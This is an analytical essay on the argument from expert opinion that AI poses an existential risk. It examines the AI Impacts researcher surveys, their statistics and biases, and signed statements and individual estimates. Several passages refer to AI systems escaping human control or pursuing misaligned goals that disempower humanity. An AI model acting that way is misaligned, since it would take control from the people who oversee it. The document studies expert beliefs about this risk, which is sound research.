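# The argument from expert opinion that AI is an existential risk

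## What is the argument from expert opinion?

The argument from expert opinion is one of several arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control over its future. According to this argument, the risk deserves weight because many informed people, when asked, give a substantial probability to an AI catastrophe. Unlike most arguments for that view, it does not describe a way the catastrophe could happen, such as AI systems pursuing goals of their own and outcompeting people.

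Much of the evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group where Katja Grace leads the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The survey polls machine learning researchers, with published results for 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median respondent has put the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad at 5% or more. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, and the mean is their average. If five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median is 5% but the mean is about 15%, because the 60% answer raises the average.

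Anyone who accepts the argument is deferring, which means moving their own belief towards someone else's because of who holds it, without judging that person's reasons. People routinely defer to doctors and structural engineers. Most of the dispute is about whether AI researchers deserve the same deference on existential risk.

### The wording and its history

Grace and Young (2024) give the argument as two claims at the end of their list, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. One is that the people best placed to judge the extent of the risk are AI researchers, forecasting experts, experts on AI risk, relevant social scientists and some others. The other is that the median member of such a group often gives "substantial credence", for example 0.4% to 5%, to AI wiping out humanity or disempowering it to a similar degree. (Credence is degree of belief, expressed as a probability.)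 Grace and Young leave the reader to take the conclusion, that AI is an existential risk, from the title of the list.

Grace and Young offer the counterargument that most of these groups have no demonstrated skill at forecasting, and they know of none that has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. This exposes a weakness in the wording, since "best placed" is only a comparison. The people best placed to predict something may still be unable to predict it, as is the case with seismologists and the date of the next large earthquake.

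A chart below the entry shows 800 randomly selected answers from the 2023 survey about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (the survey's term for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers). The chart covers only AI researchers. Its worst category, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", is close but not identical to the argument's "extinction or similar disempowerment".

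The post, dated August 13, 2024, is a snapshot of AI Impacts' wiki page *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*. The wiki version, last edited on August 15, has "e.g. 5%" where the post has "0.4% to 5%". Grace and Young don't explain the lower figure, but it is close to the 0.38% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 that the median superforecaster gave in a 2022 forecasting tournament (a superforecaster is a person selected for an unusually accurate record on short-range questions). The top of the range is more than twelve times the bottom, so a reader who sees only the wiki's 5% could easily think that the different groups of experts agree more than they do.

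Two months earlier, in a draft last edited on June 18, AI Impacts stated that the list "does not contain evidence from opinion". Expert opinion did appear on a separate AI Impacts wiki page, *Is AI an existential risk to humanity?*, last edited on July 15. That page listed it under "General evidence", a category for considerations that point to no specific scenario, and gave a figure of 5–10%, which appeared to be the median machine learning researcher's answer across different question wordings. In the August post, expert opinion is the only one of the ten arguments with no link to a fuller page of its own.

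There are reasons to hesitate before including expert opinion in a list of arguments that AI is an existential risk. In a LessWrong discussion of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, one commenter pointed out that the arguments that persuaded the experts were not themselves "experts think this". Another thought that expert opinion is an argument for people who don't know much about the topic, but an authority fallacy for everyone else. Both complaints have some merit. Someone who has worked through the other nine arguments and then adds the experts' belief as a tenth may be counting the same reasons twice, and Grace and Young warn in a footnote that their arguments often don't use independent evidence. But few people have worked through the other nine. A legislator who can't tell whether future AI systems will have dangerous goals can still find out what the people who study the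 matter think. Even a well-informed reader learns something from finding that others weighed the same reasons and ended up more or less worried than the reader did.

### The unstated steps

The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton drew up a set of questions for testing any appeal to an expert. As *Expert Authority and Ad Verecundiam Arguments* (2010) lists them, they begin with how credible the expert is as a source, whether the expert's field is the one the claim belongs to, and what the expert asserted. The last of these has an odd answer here. The median expert has not asserted that AI will cause a catastrophe. A person who gives 5% thinks that it probably won't. So the argument asks for deference to a small probability, and it gets from there to "the risk deserves weight" only with some assumptions that Grace and Young leave out:

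- The numbers that experts report reflect what they really believe.
- Those beliefs track the truth to some degree.
- A probability of a few per cent is enough to matter when the loss would be this large.

A survey answer reflects a respondent's belief only if they would give a similar answer to a differently worded question. For the results to represent AI researchers in general, the people who replied must also resemble those who didn't. If worried researchers are more likely to reply, the median will be too high. Whether the survey figures show what AI researchers believe therefore depends on question wording, sampling and response rates, and can be investigated without taking a view on AI risk.

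Sincere beliefs can still be useless as evidence. The argument works only if experts would be more likely to report this level of concern if the risk were serious than if it were not. Suppose a person starts at even odds on whether the risk is serious, and thinks that a 5% median is twice as likely if it is. On learning the median, that person should move to odds of two to one that the risk is serious. If experts would have written 5% in either case, for example because people put down 5% when they have no idea, the person should not move at all. Whether anyone should defer to these opinions depends largely on which of these accounts of the experts' answers is closer to the truth, and the missing forecasting record is directly relevant to that question.

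The argument also depends on who counts as an expert. AI researchers know how the systems work, but whether a society would lose control of them depends partly on institutions and politics, which is presumably why Grace and Young include social scientists and forecasters. Specialists in AI risk know the arguments best, but many may have entered the field because they were already worried. People can also be wrongly classed as experts. *AI Risk Surveys* (2023), a list of surveys on the subject by AI Impacts, notes a concern about the 2022 tournament's sample because the organisers had invited someone as an AI expert who was not one.

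The assumption about stakes is the easiest to quantify. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the value US policymakers place on a life, roughly $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. Jones notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to address a roughly 0.3% risk of death. For a 0.4% risk, the bottom of Grace and Young's range, the same calculation gives $40,000 per person, or about 2% of GDP a year.

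None of this relies on the value of future generations. In most of the scenarios Jones models, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year for the sake of people already alive. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to show that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

The survey answers can't be used directly in this calculation, though. Jones considers deaths within about twenty years, while most of the survey questions set no date, and several cover disempowerment as well as extinction. An answer of 5% therefore doesn't mean the respondent sees a 5% chance of everyone dying by the 2040s. The spending also has to lower the risk, and survey estimates of the risk's size are not evidence that anything would lower it.

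### Which conclusion?

A commenter on the AI Impacts blog found the list useful but complained that it doesn't separate "existential risk is possible" from "is likely". The commenter had answered the accompanying polls with likelihood in mind, and so often voted no, but noticed that an argument citing a 5% risk "clearly isn't trying to argue that it's likely". The complaint is a good one, because people use the same survey figures to argue that the risk is not negligible, that it is about 5%, and that catastrophe is likely, and these claims need very different amounts of evidence.

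The argument is meant to show that the risk is not negligible, the term AI Impacts used on its July 2024 wiki page. That can be true even if the experts' estimates are far off. If the researchers' 5% is ten times too high, the true figure is one in 200, and by Jones's arithmetic, reducing that risk is still worth a great deal of money.

A probability of "about 5%" is much harder to justify. Justifying it would require experts who are well calibrated, meaning that about one in twenty of the events they give a 5% chance happens, and nobody can check this for an event that would happen at most once. It would also require a reason to prefer the AI researchers' median to the superforecasters', which is less than a tenth as large.

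The survey medians count against the claim that catastrophe is likely. If the median is 5%, at least half of the respondents put the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 95% or higher. Anyone who thinks catastrophe is more likely than not needs other arguments for that view, and has to explain why most of the experts are too optimistic. According to the same commenter, most disputes about AI risk are over whether the probability is below 20% or above 50%, and deferring to the median expert means accepting the lower range.

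### Signed statements and individual numbers

The best-known expression of expert opinion outside surveys is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence whose signatories hold that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leaders from Meta had signed. The Center, a non-profit that does both research and advocacy, confirmed signatures by email or personal contact.

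Its stated purpose was to create common knowledge that a growing number of experts and public figures take the most severe risks seriously. The statement does this well, and nobody can now reasonably claim that no serious AI scientist worries about extinction. But it gives no probability, so a scientist who thinks the risk is 1% and one who thinks it is 50% could both sign it. The press release's headline described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", which goes further than the text the signatories agreed to. Not all the signatories are AI experts. The Center lists some as "AI Scientists" and others, including Bill Gates and a US congressman, as "Other Notable Figures".

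*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) has a narrower group of signatories, all employees of frontier AI companies. There were 1,171 at one count and more than 1,300 by September. They warn of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement does not mention extinction and gives no probability. It would be a mistake to count every signature as a vote for existential risk, because the comments that some signatories added express different concerns. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a deadly race and of what is needed to survive, Dawn Song of Meta stressed cyberattacks, and Laura Weidinger of Google began from the possibility that AI will be as transformational as electricity.

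Individual researchers sometimes give numerical estimates. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science (making AI systems act in accordance with human goals and values), publicly agreed. Axios's *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Hubinger was worried about future systems. Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026) notes that he considers the risk from existing models low.

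Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, compared this number with the medians of 5% and 10% on two questions in the 2022 survey, and called the 10% close to Hubinger's figure. Although the percentages are close, Hubinger's estimate is a good deal more pessimistic, because he was talking about the death of every human within ten years, while the survey respondents were considering extinction or severe disempowerment with no time limit.

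Other individual estimates vary widely. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collects several, from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to the view of Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, that such a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of these people mean extinction, while others also include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Hinton, who has given 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "just making a wild guess". Because the range is so wide, a writer can support almost any conclusion by choosing whom to quote.

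Motives are hard to read as well. Axios's *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from a share listing. Coxon alleged a bias in the other direction, saying that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and admit to fear in private. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that employees' concern rises with seniority, but one colleague's impression can't establish that for a whole workforce.

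This testimony doesn't show what proportion of experts share these views. Nobody knows how many people read *Pacing the Frontier* and decided not to sign, or how many of Hubinger's colleagues would have said 1% but didn't post about it. In a survey, researchers put the same questions to everyone in a defined group, including people who aren't worried. Many of them may not answer, but the researchers can report how many didn't. For example, one survey on the AI Impacts list went to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk and received 44 responses, so more than 60% did not respond.

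## What did AI researchers say in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys?

Katja Grace and her colleagues sent the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) to people who had recently published at leading machine learning venues. They kept most of the questions the same from one round to the next.

### Who took part

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) report on the first survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. In May and June 2016, 352 of them (21%) replied. The survey took about 12 minutes, and respondents were paid. Most worked in universities, and the median respondent was six years into their career.

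For the second round, the team went back to the same two conferences. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), they contacted about 4,271 people who had published there in 2021. This was a random half of the authors, because another research group was surveying the other half. Between June 12 and August 3, 2022, 738 people (17%) responded, and about a quarter of them stopped before the end.

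The 2023 survey was much larger. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and looked for an email address for everyone who had published at any of the six venues in 2022. They found 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked. In October 2023, 2,778 people (15%) answered at least one question, and 95% of those reached the end. Each respondent could claim $50 or an equivalent charitable donation. The team decided to pay everyone after testing the survey on two small random groups, because the paid group responded at a substantially higher rate than the unpaid one. The NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 sample gave answers very similar to those of the whole sample, so adding the new venues probably didn't change the results much.

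Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024, but its results don't appear to have been published. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology still listed them as "coming soon" in June 2026. The most recent published answers therefore date from October 2023, when ChatGPT had been out for less than a year.

### The questions

Every respondent in 2023 received a question, here called the outcome question, that had also appeared in the two earlier surveys. Respondents were asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, and to divide 100% between five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. The best was "extremely good", with people flourishing much more than before as the example, and the worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The three in between were good overall, roughly neutral and bad overall.

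Respondents were told to assume that HLMI will be built, so an answer of 10% is the chance of disaster if that happens, not the overall chance. A respondent who sees a 50% chance that HLMI will ever be built, and who puts 10% on "extremely bad", sees a 5% chance of disaster from HLMI. The "extremely bad" category also includes outcomes other than extinction, which is only an example.

To find out what respondents meant by "extremely bad", AI Impacts added direct questions in 2022. These don't mention HLMI and ask for a single probability. There are three versions:

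- The general question asks for the probability of "future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment.
- The loss-of-control question asks for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" will cause it.
- The 100-year question, new in 2023, repeats the general question and adds "within the next 100 years".

AI Impacts showed each respondent only one version, picked at random. In 2023 about half got the general question and about a quarter got each of the other two. This is why the 100-year question has only 655 answers from a survey of 2,778 people, even though 95% of them answered one of the three versions.

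### The results

The table gives the probabilities for "extremely bad" on the outcome question, and for extinction or disempowerment on the direct questions.

| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome question | 2016 | not reported | 5% | 9% |
| Outcome question | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% |
| Outcome question | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| General question | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
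| General question | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Loss-of-control question | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| Loss-of-control question | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 100-year question | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median answer to the outcome question was 5% in all three surveys. In a separate 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues put a similar question to authors from the same two conferences, and the median respondent gave "extremely bad" a 2% chance. They had changed the definition of HLMI, among other things, so their result doesn't show that researchers became less worried after 2016 and then more worried again. It does suggest that the 5% could have been a few points lower with different wording or a different sample.

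The mean on the outcome question rose from 9% in 2016 to 14% in 2022, then fell back to 9% in 2023. The fall is too large to be due to chance, since the share of respondents giving at least 10% dropped from 48% to 38%. But it is weak evidence that researchers had become less worried, because the means on the direct questions barely changed between 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts had also changed the order of some questions, which may have affected the answers.

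Researchers gave a somewhat lower probability to an "extremely good" outcome in the later surveys. The median fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and 2023, and the mean fell from 27% to 24% and then 23%.

### Medians, means and the spread of answers

On every question in the table, the mean is well above the median, because an answer can be at most five or ten points below the median but 90 or more above it. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that the middle half of the answers to the 2023 general question spanned 19 percentage points. The bottom of that range must be between 0% and 5%, so the top is between 19% and 24%. About a quarter of respondents therefore put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 19% or more.

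A median of 5% is the middle researcher's estimate of the chance of extinction, not the share of researchers who expect it. If all 100 researchers in a survey thought there was a 5% chance, the median would be 5% even though none of them expected extinction. If 5 were certain of extinction and the other 95 were certain it would never happen, the median would be 0% and the mean would be 5%.

The real answers are much more spread out than those in either example. On the outcome question in 2022, a quarter of respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of 0%, while nearly half gave it at least 10%. In 2023, one in ten gave it at least 25%. The share of 2023 respondents who gave at least 10% was 38% on the outcome question, 41% on the 100-year question, 47% on the general question and 51% on the loss-of-control question.

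Job and seniority explain little of this disagreement. The median answer to the direct questions was 5% among respondents in both universities and industry. On the outcome question, 58% of all respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 5%, as did 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations, but only 48% of those with at least 20 years in their field. Region mattered more, as the median on the direct questions was 10% for people who took their first degree in Asia and 5% for those who took it in Europe or North America.

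Which average to use depends on the purpose. The median better describes a typical respondent, and a few careless or extreme answers hardly affect it. But it would stay at 5% even if everyone who had answered 10% changed their answer to 90%. Someone who wants one probability from the whole group, and can't tell which members are right, may therefore prefer the mean. Grace and her colleagues do something similar when they average individual respondents' forecasts of when HLMI will arrive. If they treated extinction or disempowerment the same way, their headline figures for 2023 would be between 14% and 19%, instead of 5% or 10%.

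### The loss-of-control question

Human extinction caused by a failure to control AI is one kind of human extinction caused by AI, so the first can't be more likely than the second. But in both 2022 and 2023, the median answer to the loss-of-control question was 10%, compared with 5% for the general question.

After the 2022 survey, AI Impacts suggested two explanations. One was noise, since different people had answered each question. The other was the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture. This habit can make a specific story about humans losing control seem more probable than "future AI advances" causing the same disaster in any way.

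Noise is a much less plausible explanation for the gap now that the gap has appeared again in 2023, in a sample several times larger. It was a reasonable guess when each question had about 150 answers. The two means in 2023 were 3.2 percentage points apart. Given the number of answers and how widely they varied, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

The medians make the gap look bigger than it is, though. Respondents seem to favour round numbers like 5% and 10%, so the median tends to jump from one to the other. On the loss-of-control question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, compared with 47% on the general question. That difference of four percentage points was enough to double the median from 5% to 10%.

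Some respondents may also have misread the loss-of-control question. Someone in a hurry could have estimated how likely a catastrophe would be if humans did fail to control AI, and so given a higher number.

AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the groups should be alike on average and can fairly be compared. The comparison shows that researchers as a group give somewhat higher numbers when the question mentions a failure of control. It doesn't show that any one researcher is inconsistent, because nobody answered both questions. A respondent who gave 10% for loss of control might well have given 15% on the general question. Adding the two medians to get a total risk of 15% would count the same catastrophes twice.

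Grace makes a bolder inference in the *FAQ*, that the group as a whole thinks the total risk is at least 5%. Some respondents put the risk at 5% or more for all time, others put it at 5% or more within 100 years, and others gave at least 5% to loss of control alone. She argues that anyone who gives 5% to a narrow version of an event should give at least 5% to the broad version. But the same reasoning, applied to the 10% median for loss of control, would put the group's view of the total risk at 10% or more, and when AI Impacts asked 1,321 people about the total risk, the median was 5%. So these respondents don't reliably follow the rule that the inference depends on. Grace's conclusion still holds because of the answers to the general question, but the answers to the other two add little support.

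The mean answer to the 100-year question is 14.4%, slightly below the 16.2% for the general question. It should be lower because the period is shorter, but the difference is small enough to be chance. Respondents may believe that most of the danger will come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the time limit, and the survey results aren't enough to tell which.

The mean answer to the outcome question in 2023 was only 9%, well below the mean for any of the direct questions, although almost all the same people answered both types. This is also puzzling, because the outcome question covers any extremely bad result and assumes that HLMI exists, both of which should raise the answers. Perhaps respondents give the worst outcome a lower probability when they have to divide 100% between five outcomes than when they are asked about it alone.

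### What else the respondents said

In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes. Among the respondents who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely good" ones.

AI Impacts also asked 671 of the 2023 respondents to what extent people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstandings of AI research. About 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", and 17% chose "not much" or "hardly at all". The 2022 answers were similar. These results make it harder to argue that AI researchers as a group are alarmed.

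But they don't contradict the risk figures. The question covered every kind of concern about future AI, and a researcher can believe that most popular fears are confused and still see a 5% chance of catastrophe. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) sorted written comments from 74 people about the most important misunderstandings. Thirteen said that people underestimate how far away human-level AI is at the current rate of progress. Eleven named the belief that AI will control humans or be in conflict with them. Calling that belief a misunderstanding comes close to rejecting the existential risk itself.

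Respondents also disagreed about whether AI progress should slow down. When AI Impacts asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower rate, 38% a faster one, and 27% the current one.

They also worried more about other risks than about extinction. AI Impacts gave 1,345 respondents eleven troubling scenarios for the next thirty years and asked how much concern each deserved. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Manipulation of public opinion was second, at 79%. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were "not set right" ranked seventh, behind economic inequality and biased AI systems. Respondents could have been judging either how likely a scenario was or how bad it would be, so a low ranking doesn't necessarily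 mean they considered the scenario harmless.

Support for safety research was much broader. The share of respondents who wanted society to give it a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 36% said "more", 34% said "much more", and only 8% wanted it to have a lower priority. The definition of safety research covered any AI research whose main aim is to reduce risks. The examples included long-term existential risks but also methods for making AI systems easier to understand, so respondents who wanted more safety research weren't necessarily worried about extinction.

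AI Impacts also asked respondents about the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI might be dangerous because its goals may not match human values, and "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, compared with 39% in 2016. But only 31% thought working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI, while 39% thought it was equally valuable and 30% less valuable.

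## Do the survey figures show what AI researchers believe?

Critics of the 2023 survey doubt that the people who answered resemble the 85% who didn't. They also doubt that those who wrote "5%" meant a probability of about one in twenty. Grace replies to most of these critics in the AI Impacts FAQ.

### The researchers who didn't answer

Non-response bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who don't. In the forum discussion of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), one commenter argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey, and pointed out that the medical journal JAMA asks for response rates above 60%. Grace replies in the FAQ that the survey's 15% response rate is normal. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, and suggested about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. That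 is a good defence of how her team ran the survey, but a sample with a normal response rate can still be biased.

Grace's stronger replies are about how a bias could have arisen. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction first came up on the third. Few people dropped out later. She calculates that the median would still be 5% even if the 5% who didn't finish were the least worried people in the sample and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the direct question.

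People who work on AI safety probably responded at a higher rate. A handful wrote to Grace's team to check that colleagues with an interest in safety had been invited. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them gave "extremely bad" at least 5% on the outcome question, excluding them would only lower the share of respondents who did so from 57.8% to about 53%, and the median would stay at 5%. Grace also found a median answer of 5% to the direct questions among respondents who had thought about these impacts "a little" or "very little".

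So committed worriers didn't produce the 5% median. A much milder bias could still have done so, as some arithmetic shows. Respondents made up 15% of the people AI Impacts reached, and 57.8% of them gave at least 5%, so they account for 8.7% of everyone invited. For the overall median to be 5% or more, half of everyone invited must give at least 5%, and the rest of that half has to come from the 85% who didn't respond. The share of non-respondents needed is

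(0.50 − 0.15 × 0.578) / 0.85 = 0.486

The true median is below 5% if fewer than about 48.6% of non-respondents would have put the risk at 5% or more. That share is only nine percentage points lower than among respondents. A gap of that size would arise if 17% of the researchers who put the risk at 5% or more had responded, compared with 13% of the others, a ratio of about 1.4.

A difference of that size is quite possible. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who took part in the same discussion, noted that some groups were about 1.5 times as likely to respond as others, for example junior authors compared with senior ones. He thought the invitation was too vague for opinions about risk to plausibly make a threefold difference. The table shows what various differences would mean for the outcome question. "More worried" means giving at least 5% in the middle column and at least 10% in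 the last.

| How much likelier the more worried were to respond | Share of everyone invited giving at least 5% | Share of everyone invited giving at least 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No difference | 58% | 38% |
| 1.5 times | 48% | 29% |
| 2 times | 41% | 23% |
| 3 times | 31% | 17% |
| 12 times | 10% | 5% |

The exact median is therefore fragile, and arguments shouldn't depend much on whether it is 5% or 3%. The evidence that concern is widespread is much stronger. Even with the threefold difference that Christiano considers implausible, nearly a third of researchers would put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. For that share to be as low as one in ten, fewer than 2% of non-respondents would have to hold this view, compared with 58% of respondents. It is hard to think of anything that would make the two groups differ so much.

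Grace's team has data on non-respondents that suggest bias in both directions. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those who did respond gave higher risk figures, so correcting for this would raise the survey's figures slightly. Correcting for seniority would probably lower them. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation, and suggested in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys attract junior people with less email to answer. Senior authors were less likely to respond, and among respondents with at least 20 years in their field, only 48% put the risk at 5% or more. If every non-respondent had answered as this group did, the median would be just under 5%. Most non-respondents have less experience than that, so the real effect must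 be smaller.

Some people also refuse because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he declined to take part in 2023 after reading the questions, because many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. In 2024 Grace gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part. Twelve people used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as advocacy for slowing AI down. Grace infers from this that perhaps 10% of non-respondents might have such motives, though she thinks even that is unlikely. If 10% did, and all of them would have answered below 5% while the others resembled respondents, 53% of everyone invited would still give at least 5%. If two in twelve did, the share would be just under half, and twelve people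 are far too few to tell which case is closer to the truth.

The commenter who raised the problem suggested inviting fewer people and paying them more. Grace replied that her team had tried paying $100 the year before and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". The FAQ still lists much higher payments for some respondents as a way to estimate the remaining bias. That seems worth trying, because getting the same answers from a well-paid random group with a 40% or 50% response rate would resolve most of this dispute.

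### Funding and framing

AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both promote effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and counts AI among the main threats to humanity's survival. According to Scientific American, some AI researchers suspect that these links biased the survey towards alarming results.

Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the survey's money goes to paying respondents, to reduce non-response bias. She says it would be "weird" to spend $100,000 reducing a bias and then feel obliged to bring it back. She also told the magazine that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to the view that AI will drive humanity extinct.

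This is a reasonable answer to an accusation of rigging. It doesn't address the milder worry that a group interested in existential risk will naturally ask about it, and that being asked makes people take the idea more seriously. But the questions are public, so critics can judge the wording without guessing at motives.

Dietterich mainly objects to the wording because some questions require respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, after which almost any result could support an alarming conclusion. He is right that the outcome question therefore can't be used to estimate the overall risk. But the direct questions don't include the assumption, and their means were higher. Some results also could not have been made to sound alarming. If most respondents had answered 0%, people who dismiss the worry would routinely cite the survey.

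Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that it encourages speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism". A more specific question might not have produced lower estimates, since the loss-of-control question comes closest to naming a mechanism and got the highest ones. But that result also supports the critics' broader point, because it means a few words about the cause can change the answers.

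The order of the questions is somewhat reassuring, because half of the respondents in 2023 considered everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey first mentioned extinction. Mitchell also criticized AI Impacts for leaving out the main AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES. Including them would have broadened the sample, though it is hard to predict which way the median would have moved.

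### Extinction or disempowerment?

The direct questions ask about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent could answer 20% while giving extinction itself no chance, if the outcome they have in mind is people surviving indefinitely under the control of machines. Grace explains in the FAQ that her team wanted to cover every outcome that would effectively be the end of humanity, including those in which some people are still alive. She grants that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the answers. Some respondents wrote about other outcomes in their comments, and in her experience AI researchers often express more concern about those.

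The probability a respondent gives to extinction alone can't be higher than their answer to the combined question, but the survey doesn't show how much lower it is. The combined question still suits the argument from expert opinion fairly well, since existential risk covers both outcomes.

News coverage mostly left out this distinction. Scientific American describes the headlines of January 2024 as variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) is one example. In a picture caption, Gizmodo likewise reduced the loss-of-control question to "human extinction". Grace and colleagues also put the results in their preprint under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?", and readers can learn that the answers cover more than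 extinction only from the full wording of the questions.

### Does 5% mean 5%?

People are bad at expressing very small probabilities. Someone who thinks an event is extremely unlikely, but can't rule it out, may write 1% or 5% because those are the small numbers that come to mind.

An experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) suggests that the way a question is asked can greatly change the answers. They asked college graduates for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Some of them first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their answers were lower than the others' by a factor of almost a million. A reduction of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million, which few people would call a substantial risk.

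Grace doubts that the result carries over to her respondents, and gives several reasons in the FAQ:

- A person whose real estimate is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally choose 0% or 1%.
- Many respondents answered 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if they too meant something tiny.
- She knows of only one observation of the effect, and an extreme one.
- Even if the effect is real, the lower answers may not be the more accurate ones.
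- Respondents who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers, whereas one would expect them to have come across rare events and lowered their estimates.

The second reason is the most persuasive. About half the respondents to the general question gave at least 10%, and a rounding habit can't plausibly explain all of those answers. The last reason is weaker than it looks, because people who already find the risk plausible are more likely to spend time thinking about it.

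The first reason depends on respondents having a number in mind before they see the question, and many probably don't. Someone with only a vague sense that catastrophe is unlikely but possible could sincerely write 5% on one form and "1 in a million" on another. One commenter on Grace's post guessed that many people put 5% for "small chance, don't know". Respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else, which helps Grace against the charge of non-response bias but also fits the commenter's guess rather well. Christiano considered respondents' lack of developed views a much bigger complication than non-response. He thought typical machine learning researchers hadn't considered AI's impacts seriously but intuitively found a range of bad outcomes plausible.

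Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers' quantitative training might protect them from an effect like the one Karger's team found. But it doesn't protect them from framing effects in general, in which a change of wording changes people's answers even though the substance is nearly the same. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116, and Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap.

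AI Impacts already assigns different wordings at random, so it could test this directly by showing some respondents the lightning example and asking for "1 in X". Until someone does this with AI researchers, the safest reading of a 5% answer is that the respondent regards catastrophe as a real possibility, and the figure should not be treated as a measured quantity twice as large as 2.5%.

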